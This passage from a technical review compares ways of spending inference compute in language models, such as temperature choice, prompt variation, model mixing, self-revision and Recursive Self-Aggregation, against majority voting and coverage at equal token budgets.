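Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to follow its most probable line of reasoning, whether that line is right or wrong. If the temperature gets too high, accuracy per sample falls. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, explain that this drop can be sudden because one badly chosen token makes further errors more likely. As they raised the temperature, the model's uncertainty about the next token grew slowly and then rose sharply, which they take as the sign that quality is collapsing.

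With Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, majority-vote accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined. As with Codex, the best temperature was low for a few samples and higher for many. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. They add 0.1 when the answer is chosen by score instead of by vote, since then only one sample has to be right.

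The choice of temperature may matter less for a stronger model. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on the 50 olympiad-level problems from the AIMO 3 competition, with a vote over eight samples. Single runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8 scored 38 and 40. The average over 21 runs at 1.0 was 39.3, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so both scores are within the ordinary variation between runs.

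#### One temperature or several

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the samples over many temperatures, because their models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. Averaged over four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, this raised coverage by 7.3 percentage points compared with sampling only at 0.6. But they drew 1,024 samples at each temperature, so the mixture used about 12 times as many samples as the single temperature. In the one comparison with nearly equal numbers of samples, Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, the mixture gained 6.7 points, which is two problems out of 30. The largest gain, 18 points, came from a multiple-choice test, where more attempts also mean more lucky guesses.

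In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) compared the strategies at equal numbers of samples. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models on three benchmarks, and used the success rates to calculate the best possible mixture. Each fixed temperature fell about 10% behind this mixture for at least some values of N. Most of that gap disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit each N.

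An invented example shows why a compromise temperature does so well. One question has a 3% success rate at a low temperature and almost none at a high one, and a second question is the reverse. If 100 samples are split evenly between the two temperatures, each question gets 50 useful samples and is solved with probability 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. A temperature in between has a lower success rate on each question, but all 100 samples are useful for both. It solves each question 87% of the time if that rate is 2%, and 63% of the time if it is 1%. The two approaches break even at about 1.5%, so splitting is better only if the compromise has less than about half the success rate of each question's best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty often share a temperature that stays above this threshold.

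They also found that the best temperature depends mainly on N. Temperature matters most for questions with p near 1/N, since those with p far above it get solved at any sensible temperature and those with p far below it at none. One can therefore tune the temperature on known problems at the baseline's N, even if those problems are somewhat easier or harder than the real ones. Without known problems, a reasonable fallback is to spread samples evenly over a range of temperatures, which gave coverage not far below that of a well-tuned single temperature.

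### Varied prompts

Users can vary the prompt even on hosted models that don't let them change the temperature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, gave each sample a slightly different prompt. Their simplest changes add a random sentence from a prepared list, such as a role ("mentor", "optimizer"), an instruction about how to write the code, or a passage from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". More elaborate versions ask a language model to reword the question or suggest an approach to include in the prompt.

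On APPS, a set of programming problems, the simple changes raised GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage with ten samples by as much as 54% in relative terms at a fixed temperature of 0.6. The gain shrank to 15.9% when Wang and colleagues used the best temperature for the role prompts and for the unchanged prompt, so tuning the temperature alone could have produced much of the original gain. Suggested approaches increased the gain further, but generating them takes extra calls, often to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. A comparison at equal compute would have to count those calls, and part of the benefit may come from the second model's knowledge.

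Wang and colleagues also prove that varied prompts lower the chance that all samples fail, by a factor that grows with the number of samples. The proof assumes that the prompts differ in how well they work on a given question, and that on average they work about as well as the original. The second assumption is why changes must stay relevant. If a new prompt halves a small success rate, matching the original coverage takes about twice as many samples. A line of nonsense verse that the model ignores is therefore less harmful than a sensible-sounding instruction that leads it to a worse approach.

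Nitarach tested several prompts on the AIMO 3 problems. Besides the original, three others told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it. These scored 37, 39 and 36 when each was used for all eight samples. Three mixtures of the four prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, against the baseline average of 39.3. Two of the mixtures scored above that average and all three were within one standard deviation of it, which suggests that any effect was too small to detect. Nitarach instead concludes that more variety makes results worse. Results from a single run can be unreliable. A fifth prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, and then 38 and 34 when repeated.

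The two studies don't contradict each other because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, while Nitarach scored the answer that won the vote. A prompt that produces a rare correct solution raises coverage but doesn't change which answer wins the vote.

### Branching within a chain

Reasoning models spend most of their tokens on working and few on the final write-up. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this to get many answers from one chain:

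1. Generate a full chain of reasoning and divide it into 16 segments of equal length.
2. Cut the chain after the first segment, after the second, and so on to the end.
3. At each cut, have the model stop reasoning and write a solution from what it has so far.

If the working takes 10,000 tokens and each solution takes 500 (invented figures), one ordinary sample uses 10,500 tokens. Writing 16 solutions from the same working uses 18,000, while 16 separate samples would use 168,000.

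The 16 answers share their working up to the cut, so they are not 16 samples in the sense used here. If the model misreads the question in the first segment, every branch inherits the mistake. The answers still differ enough to be useful, since Liao and colleagues got higher coverage from branching than from drawing more complete chains with the same number of tokens. The gain was largest on GPQA, but GPQA is multiple-choice, so answers from unfinished reasoning may often be guesses.

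For selection, early branches can do harm. Liao and colleagues drew 16 chains per question from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and chose among the answers by vote or with a reward model. The average accuracies were:

| Answers taken from each chain | Majority vote | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| One at each of the 16 points | 65.3% | 61.4% |
| One at each of the last four points | 69.9% | 68.0% |
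| Four at each of the last four points | 71.3% | 70.8% |

Using every branch lowered the vote's accuracy, because there are many answers from early cuts and they are less often right. Keeping only the last four branches raised it by 3.2 points. The rows don't use equal numbers of tokens, but with the invented token counts above, the third would use only 14% more than the first.

Branching can also save tokens. In another test, three small models gave a provisional answer after 6,144 tokens of reasoning and every 2,048 tokens after that, and stopped as soon as an answer recurred. This cut token use by about 20%, and average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

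### Mixing models

Iyengar proves that replacing some of model A's samples with samples from model B helps exactly when B does better than A on the problems that A would still fail after all N attempts. B's average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because it includes the problems that A solves anyway.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were unrelated.

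Mixing can therefore be worse than using one well-chosen model. Iyengar measured how far several rules fell short of the best allocation in hindsight, averaged over a range of budgets:

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the budget evenly among all models | 16.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Choose models and numbers with a pilot test | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

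The strongest model did badly on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its samples, while three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model already reached 36%. On CodeContests, its difference from the pilot test was not statistically significant.

#### Shared failures and shared answers

Coverage depends only on how often all the models fail on the same problem, whether or not their wrong answers match. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) looked for questions that all 67 models got wrong among 330 from MATH-500. It first reported 17, but an audit traced 16 to grading defects and one to a truncated answer, leaving none. Harder tasks do include problems that no system solves. According to Iyengar, all 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed to resolve the same 26 of its 500 issues.

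Voting also works less well when models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so picking the best model from each of several companies may add less variety than it seems to.

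*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, which would lower its accuracy even without shared errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

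### Training for varied errors

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. *D-FUSEr*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains the model to make more varied mistakes by rewarding wrong answers for differing from one another, in addition to rewarding correctness. On problem B from the first section, more varied mistakes would let the right answer win the vote with no change in the success rate. The paper proves that one model has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher expected accuracy under majority voting.

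In its second method, the anti-vote, the model gives its own answer in each sample and also names the mistake it expects to be most common. The selection rule then gives less weight to answers that many samples name as mistakes. In a simplified version, each anti-vote cancels one vote. In problem B, the wrong answer, 36, led the right one, 40, by three votes to two. If both samples that answered 40 name 36 as the common mistake, and the other three name neither, 40 wins by two to one. But if the three samples that answered 36 all name 40, then 40 does even worse than before. Anti-votes help only when the model recognises the tempting wrong answer more reliably than it avoids it. The paper works out conditions that guarantee an improvement.

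*D-FUSEr* reports that both methods improved voting on four benchmarks with three model families, without lowering the accuracy of single samples. Its abstract describes the gains as substantial but gives no figures.

### Scattered errors without a solution

More variety can make a set of samples look better even when none of them is correct. Suppose the right answer is 50 and all five samples give 36. After a change of prompt, they give 36, 31, 44, 28 and 17. The collision index has dropped from 1 to 0, and the low agreement is now a reason to doubt the answer, but the vote still returns a wrong one.

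More varied samples therefore don't prove that a change has produced new correct solutions. Checking this requires measuring coverage on problems with known answers before and after the change, with the same N and about the same number of tokens. If voting accuracy rises but coverage doesn't, the change has only made the wrong answers agree less often, and a system that already has an exact checker will gain nothing from it.

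## Comparing with self-revision at equal cost

A model can also revise an earlier attempt instead of starting again. Self-revision is a useful case for learning how to test any alternative to best-of-N sampling, because it nearly always makes the model write much more text.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and debate

Self-Refine is one of three prompting methods from 2023 that are the standard examples of self-revision. The model answers the question, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls to the model, one for the first answer and two for each round.

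In Reflexion, the model judges after each attempt whether its answer is correct. If so, it stops; otherwise, it writes a short reflection on what may have gone wrong and tries the problem again with that reflection in the prompt.

In a debate, several copies of the model each answer separately, read one another's solutions and update their own. A majority vote over their final answers gives the result. With three copies and two rounds of updates, a debate takes nine model calls.

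Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested all three on small Qwen2.5 models. With the 3-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, debate solved 64.0% of the problems using 4,814 tokens per question, while a single sample solved 55.7% using 550. A vote over as many samples as fit in 4,814 tokens solved 66.4%, so debate's eight-point gain over a single sample is not evidence that debating helps.

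### The procedure

The comparison needs one pool of samples from the same model, on the same questions and with the same grader.

1. Count every token the rival generates, including criticisms, reflections, discarded drafts and verdicts on its own work.
2. Draw a pool of samples for each question. Mirzaei drew 16.
3. Build the voting curve. For each N, pick N samples at random from the pool, take the vote, and record whether it was right and how many tokens those samples used. Repeat this a few hundred times and average.
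4. Read the curve at the rival's average cost.
5. Subtract the two scores question by question, average the differences and calculate a confidence interval.
6. Correct for the number of methods tested.
7. Plot coverage from the same pool.
8. List the problems that the rival solves and none of the samples do.

Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 illustrates the middle steps. It scored 66.7% and used 2,627 tokens per question. A single sample used 536 tokens, so 2,627 tokens are enough for 4.9 samples. A straight line between the points for four and six samples on Mirzaei's curve gives 73.0% at that token count, which puts Self-Refine 6.3 percentage points behind. The real curve flattens as N grows, so the straight line runs slightly below it, which slightly favours Self-Refine.

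To compute the interval, Mirzaei drew 150 questions at random from the 150 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference. Over 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results ran from −11.1 to −2.0 points. Pairing by question narrows this interval because a hard question tends to lower both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference.

The correction matters because testing more methods makes it more likely that one of them looks unusual by chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Self-Refine's p-value was the second smallest of four in its group, so it was multiplied by three, from about 0.006 to 0.018, which is still significant. If the correction covers all 36 of Mirzaei's comparisons, the multiplier is around 30 and the result is no longer significant.

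#### Coverage and the problems no sample solves

If a competing method scores above majority voting but below coverage with the same compute, a better selection rule might match it using ordinary samples. No selection rule applied to those samples could match a method that scores above coverage, because coverage already counts every problem with at least one correct sample.

A rival method with a lower average score may still solve a few problems that sampling never does, which would make it worth keeping for those. But sixteen failed samples are weak evidence that sampling can't solve a problem, because a problem with a 17% success rate still produces sixteen failures about one time in twenty. A good control is a second pool of samples that uses as many tokens as the rival method. If this pool solves as many of the missed problems as the rival does, extra attempts alone can explain the rival's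 additional solutions.

#### What else can tilt the comparison

In a fair comparison, the self-revision method has no access to the answer key, even for deciding when to stop. Stopping as soon as the answer is right requires a perfect verifier, which real users don't have.

Counting only generated tokens also understates the compute that revision uses, because most of these methods have the model reread earlier drafts, while voting has it reread only the question. Mirzaei counted the input tokens for one method, in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks the best. The model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Including input tokens made the method look worse for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

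### Thirty-six comparisons

Mirzaei used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The study repeated, more carefully, an earlier one by Junlin Wang and colleagues, which had found that voting often wins with comparable compute but had given no confidence intervals.

Besides the three methods above, Mirzaei tested a single greedy chain, Plan-and-Solve (the model writes a plan before solving), a version of Reflexion that always retries three times, and the method in which the model picks from eight samples. Mirzaei ran only four of the seven methods on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows each method's difference from voting at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is still significant after correction within the column.

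| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, always retrying | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
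| Model picks from eight | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method did significantly better than voting, and ten of the 36 results were significantly worse. Only the two largest deficits, 14.1 and 10.1 points, remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole table. Every result in the last three rows is negative, but Mirzaei grouped those three methods only after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive.

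Self-Refine's raw accuracy was identical to that of a single greedy chain in five of the six columns, though it used about five or six times as many tokens. Its rewrites either changed few answers or made as many wrong as they corrected.

Most of the non-significant results don't rule out a real difference. With 150 questions, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least about five or six points, so planning, for example, could still have a small benefit.

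#### Counting and picking from the same samples

The method in which the model picks from eight samples allows a cleaner test, because one can count votes among the same eight and change only the selection rule.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
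| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models. The gap was one or two points with the largest model and could be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, so position bias accounts for much of its gap.

The gap closed mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On MATH-500, the model's pick differed from the vote on 55 questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 24 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Even with the largest model, when the two differed and one was right, the pick was right only a third of the time. Those counts are small, and Mirzaei used a single short prompt that asked for the best solution. The group scoring that Buvanesh and colleagues tested might have done better.

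#### A method that never ran

Reflexion looks good in the first two columns, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. It never reflected or retried, so those results measure a single reasoning chain followed by a self-check. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions. When Mirzaei forced the smaller model to retry, Reflexion's 3.9-point advantage on GSM8K became a 5.0-point deficit. Evaluations of methods that make revision optional should therefore report how often revision occurred.

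Mirzaei also found a scoring bug that had changed a headline result. The analysis code took a majority vote over any record that contained several solutions, so it discarded the model's pick when scoring the picking method. This made the method appear 0.3 to 3.2 points better than voting. Mirzaei noticed the error because the method's accuracy matched the vote's to the decimal place in every setting.

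A second fault came from the server, which rejected 151 requests because eight long solutions didn't fit in the prompt. The remaining questions were much easier. On MATH-500, a single chain from the smallest model scored 67.9% on the 78 remaining questions and 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei reran the rejected requests. Dropping them would have given the picking method an easier test than the other methods.

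#### How far the result goes

These are small models from 2024 with 8-bit weights, and both benchmarks test mathematics. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways and there is no majority answer to compare it with. Mirzaei also used only one set of prompts per method and ran each method once.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per call is a more specific weakness. It cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer, which hurts a single final draft more than a vote that can ignore a few unfinished samples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 questions that every method had answered. Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while the picking method went from 2.4 points behind to a significant lead of 2.7 points. Those questions are easier than average,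 so neither analysis is clearly the right one, but part of voting's lead comes from being able to ignore unfinished answers.

### Why revision often leaves a wrong answer wrong

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then, without any special prompt, try another approach within the same chain. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), compared the first solution in such chains with the later ones, using five models on the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond. When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were also wrong in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and test. (The paper reports 75% to 83%, but as a share of a larger group that also includes right answers that turned wrong.) Changes from right to wrong were about 2 to 24 times as common as changes from wrong to right.

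Jiang and colleagues use "forest" to describe how errors spread. One early error causes others, which cause more, so each original error grows into a tree. Correcting a later error doesn't help much while the original remains, because the model keeps drawing false conclusions from it. They also inserted prompts pointing out early errors. Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67% of the time during its first solution, but during later solutions it usually either reworded the faulty logic or changed nothing.

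A wrong first solution also suggests that the problem is hard, so a fresh sample would probably fail too. The low repair rate is therefore evidence against revision only if fresh samples do better on the same problems. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five models either revise their first answers or answer again without seeing them. On 709 four-option mathematics questions, the two methods gave statistically indistinguishable results for four of the models. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did 2 points worse when revising, but it did 1.8 points better on 250 questions about the order of events. Revising also lowered the mathematics scores of two newer models, by 0.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 for GPT-5.2.

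#### Telling the model that it was wrong

A model might fail to revise well because it can't tell which answers are wrong, or because it can't find better ones. To separate these causes, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was correct, without giving the right answer. This raised accuracy on the mathematics questions by only 1.1 to 7.4 points over revision without that feedback.

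With four options, a model that drops its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. The share of wrong answers that the models actually corrected was:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Mistral Large | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17% |

Mistral Large started at 75.0% and reached 77.6%. A program that kept its correct answers and guessed at random on the rest would have reached 83.3%. The models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, so the signal helped mostly by stopping them from changing those answers.

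Without the signal, the models still changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer. That seems too strong as a general rule, because substituting a solution back into an equation can expose a mistake without any outside information.

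#### Less exploration

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, by Gu, De and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, tests three explanations for why revision does worse than separate sampling. In experiments with Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on the 2025 AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, separate samples did better than the same number of successive revisions. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than an instruction to find and fix problems.

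A vote or selection rule does not fully explain the advantage of separate samples over successive revisions. Applying the same rule to the revisions narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. The longer prompt created by earlier answers doesn't explain it either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left accuracy unchanged, at 62% to 63%.

The remaining problem was a lack of exploration. Revised solutions resembled one another more than separate samples did, and the models spent less time reasoning before each new one. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth answers had almost the same text and the same wrong result, 147 instead of 735. Revision makes the shared mistakes described in earlier sections more persistent, because each attempt depends on the previous one as well as on the model.

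However, Gu and colleagues matched the methods on the number of solutions rather than tokens. Later revisions used less thinking and so fewer tokens, which means a comparison at equal token counts would probably be more favorable to revision.

### Feedback from outside

Running a program gives the model information it can't get by rereading the code. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, revision using error messages from the public tests still did worse than separate sampling, partly because a program can pass those tests and still be wrong. Error messages from the full set of tests, including the hidden ones used for grading, closed the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but a 7-billion-parameter model still did better with separate samples. Few users have a complete set of tests, and those who do can also use it to select among separate samples.

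Executed programs can help on mathematics too. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 responses from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition questions. They then drew eight more responses and replaced the vote's answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. When they used eight programs instead and required at least six to agree, the method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and replaced no correct ones with wrong answers. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 questions and replaced 0.7 correct ones.

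Reporting corrected and spoiled answers separately is good practice for any revision method, because the same net gain can come from a few safe changes or many risky ones. Ma and Zhang's results also help explain why selecting more carefully from the original samples wasn't enough. When the vote was wrong, those samples included the right answer only 43% of the time.

Their tests with a second model also show why the choice of baseline matters. Responses from a stronger model improved a weak model's vote at some thresholds, but a vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone did better, without needing the weak model's 16.

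### Models trained to revise

Mirzaei's models had no training in revision. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for it, using a method that discards most of each draft. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, summarises the attempt in a paragraph or two, deletes the original and starts the next attempt from the summary. It can use the summary to check the earlier result, continue the same approach or try another. On the November 2025 round of HMMT, a student mathematics competition, a single attempt by the original model scored 39.8%. Twelve rounds scored:

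| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors, then correct | 46.7% | 62.1% |
| Self-Refine | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 66.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from training on mathematics in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without revision training, raised the single-attempt score to 48.3%, and the resulting model scored 60.2% with Reasoning Cache.

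In a more relevant test, Wu, Qu and colleagues compared one chain of 16 summarised attempts with a vote over 16 separate attempts on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. Both methods had a budget of 256,000 tokens. The chain did clearly better, even without the special training. Mirzaei found the opposite, but the two studies used models of different age and ability, and different methods of revision. Passing on a summary instead of the full draft seems to matter, since it beat Self-Refine at every budget when both were tested on the same model without the special training.

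They also tried problems that the original model had failed in all 256 separate samples. With 16 chains per problem, at least one chain succeeded on 20% of these problems before training and nearly 35% after. But a model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it solves about 1% of the time, and 16 chains of 16 attempts make another 256 attempts. A second batch of 256 ordinary samples might also have solved some of these problems, so it is the right control for the 20%.

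#### Competitive programming

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and several universities, reports a similar advantage for revision on 456 difficult programming problems. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, check it eight times and revise it when the verdict was negative. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, revision solved 49% of the problems and separate sampling solved 45%. Both methods used the model's own verdicts to choose among the programs.

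This comparison used a model trained for the whole cycle of writing, checking and revising. Its single attempts solved about 34% of the problems, while those of a version trained separately on writing and checking solved 38%. A best-of-N baseline should use whichever version samples better, so self-revision's four-point lead may be partly due to the choice of model.

Revision alone levelled off at about 55%. Running 16 separate chains of up to 16 rounds each reached 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem. The separate chains tried different approaches, which a single chain had stopped doing.

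That 61% is also roughly the coverage of 16 ordinary samples from the separately trained version, which took about a million tokens. Plain sampling would therefore have used far fewer tokens for someone with a reliable test suite, and its coverage rose to 73% with 256 samples. Without such a suite, the extra tokens gave about the same accuracy as perfect selection from those 16 samples.

### Longer reasoning or more samples

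A model can also use its tokens for a longer chain of reasoning from the start, which helps most when each step needs the result of the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on long sequences of steps. One version reasoned before answering at each turn, and the other answered directly and took a vote over as many answers as the same number of tokens allowed. Voting helped slightly but came nowhere near the accuracy of reasoning. If a model can't do the calculation without writing out its reasoning, its direct answers are mostly guesses, however many it samples.

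The advantage is less clear for models that already reason at length. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared three ways of choosing among a model's responses on the 2024 AIME: taking the longest, the shortest, or a vote. The vote was generally best, and for most models the shortest response was right more often than the longest. Wrong responses also tended to be longer. Hard questions lead to both long responses and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Measuring the effect of length requires varying the token limit on the same questions and comparing each setting with a vote that uses the same total number of tokens.

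## Combining several samples into a new answer

A model can also read several of its own samples and write a new solution based on them. Unlike a selection rule, this can in principle succeed even when every sample is wrong.

Suppose a bakery makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, sells three quarters of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of five. How many bags does it fill? In this invented example, two samples go wrong at different steps:

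| Step | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Combined solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls made | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 160 (wrong) | 180 |
| Rolls left | 3/4 of 180 = 135 (wrong) | 1/4 of 160 = 40 | 1/4 of 180 = 45 |
| Bags | 135 / 5 = 27 | 40 / 5 = 8 | 45 / 5 = 9 |

Neither sample gives the right answer, 9, so no vote or judge could have picked it. A model that reads both can take the multiplication from sample 1 and the remaining quarter from sample 2, if it recognises which steps are right. But it could also reach 9 by ignoring both samples and solving the problem again, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined them.

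### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) repeats the combining step many times. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw N samples, which form the first population.
2. Pick K solutions at random from the population and ask the model to write an improved solution based on them. Do this N times, with a new random group each time.
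3. Replace the old population with the N new solutions.
4. After T rounds, return a random member of the last population.

Their usual settings were N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, which they matched with a vote over 160 separate samples. They also tested revising a single answer over ten steps. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct were:

| Benchmark | One sample | Revising one answer | Vote over 160 | RSA |
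|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning Gym games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.6% | 51.4% | – | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

LiveCodeBench has no score for the vote because correct programs are rarely identical. The vote scored slightly higher than RSA on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so RSA's lead over the vote is about one and a half problems on AIME and nearly four on HMMT.

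The two methods used equal numbers of generations, but not equal numbers of tokens. After the first round, the model also has to read four earlier solutions for every generation. Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Squeeze Evolve* that a method like RSA can generate 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer. With that many tokens, voting could use several times more samples, although its accuracy often levels off well before 160 samples.

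#### Results on ARC-AGI-2

Venkatraman and colleagues also tested RSA on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. On the public evaluation set, RSA raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%.

Scores have since risen much further, partly because of better models. Maheswaran and colleagues report 93.3% for RSA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $28.85 per task. Their method, Squeeze Evolve, calls the model only when the solutions in a group disagree and otherwise keeps the shared answer. It scored 97.5% at $7.74 per task. A version that used a single round of combining and a cheaper model for the milder disagreements got the same score at $5.93 per task.

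After that single round, accuracy already matched the coverage of the samples, so a perfect selection rule would have done equally well without writing any new solutions. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another system for the same benchmark and separates the effect of selecting a solution from that of writing a new one. A judge that picked among complete solutions solved seven more tasks than a majority vote did. Letting the judges also write new solutions, which they did 17 times, added one more task.

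### How a correct solution spreads

Venkatraman and colleagues found that RSA's accuracy converges to the coverage of its population over successive rounds. Coverage stayed about level in mathematics and fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that RSA mostly spreads correct solutions already in the population.

If exactly one of N solutions is correct, each random group of K solutions includes it with probability K/N, so on average K of the N groups include it. If the model returns a correct solution from such a group with probability r, and every other group fails, the next population contains Kr correct solutions on average. The correct solution tends to spread if Kr is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. When K = 1, Kr can't exceed 1, which fits Venkatraman and colleagues' finding that the largest improvement came from raising K from 1 to 2.

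A correct solution can also disappear by chance. With N = 16 and K = 4, the next population contains no correct solution with probability (1 − r/4)^16, where r is the model's success rate on groups that include the correct solution. This probability is about 5% if r is two thirds, but 44% if r is one fifth. Each round replaces the whole population, so the original correct sample is lost too.

Bad solutions can spread in the same way. Buvanesh and colleagues ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench and found that increasing the population from 8 to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 percentage points, despite using about 16 times as much computation. On one problem, the model sometimes tried to call a tool to test its code, which the benchmark didn't allow. With a population of 128, the share of these failed responses grew from 5.8% to 40% over the rounds. They stayed rare with a population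 of 8, which often starts with none.

Buvanesh and colleagues then had the model score all solutions after each round and combine only the top half. Larger populations now improved accuracy, which rose from 40% to 87% on the problem with the tool calls.

RSA may find correct solutions that were missing from the original samples even when average coverage stays level, because gains on some problems could offset losses on others. But *V_1* (2026) reports that accuracy after combining samples rarely exceeds the coverage of the original samples.

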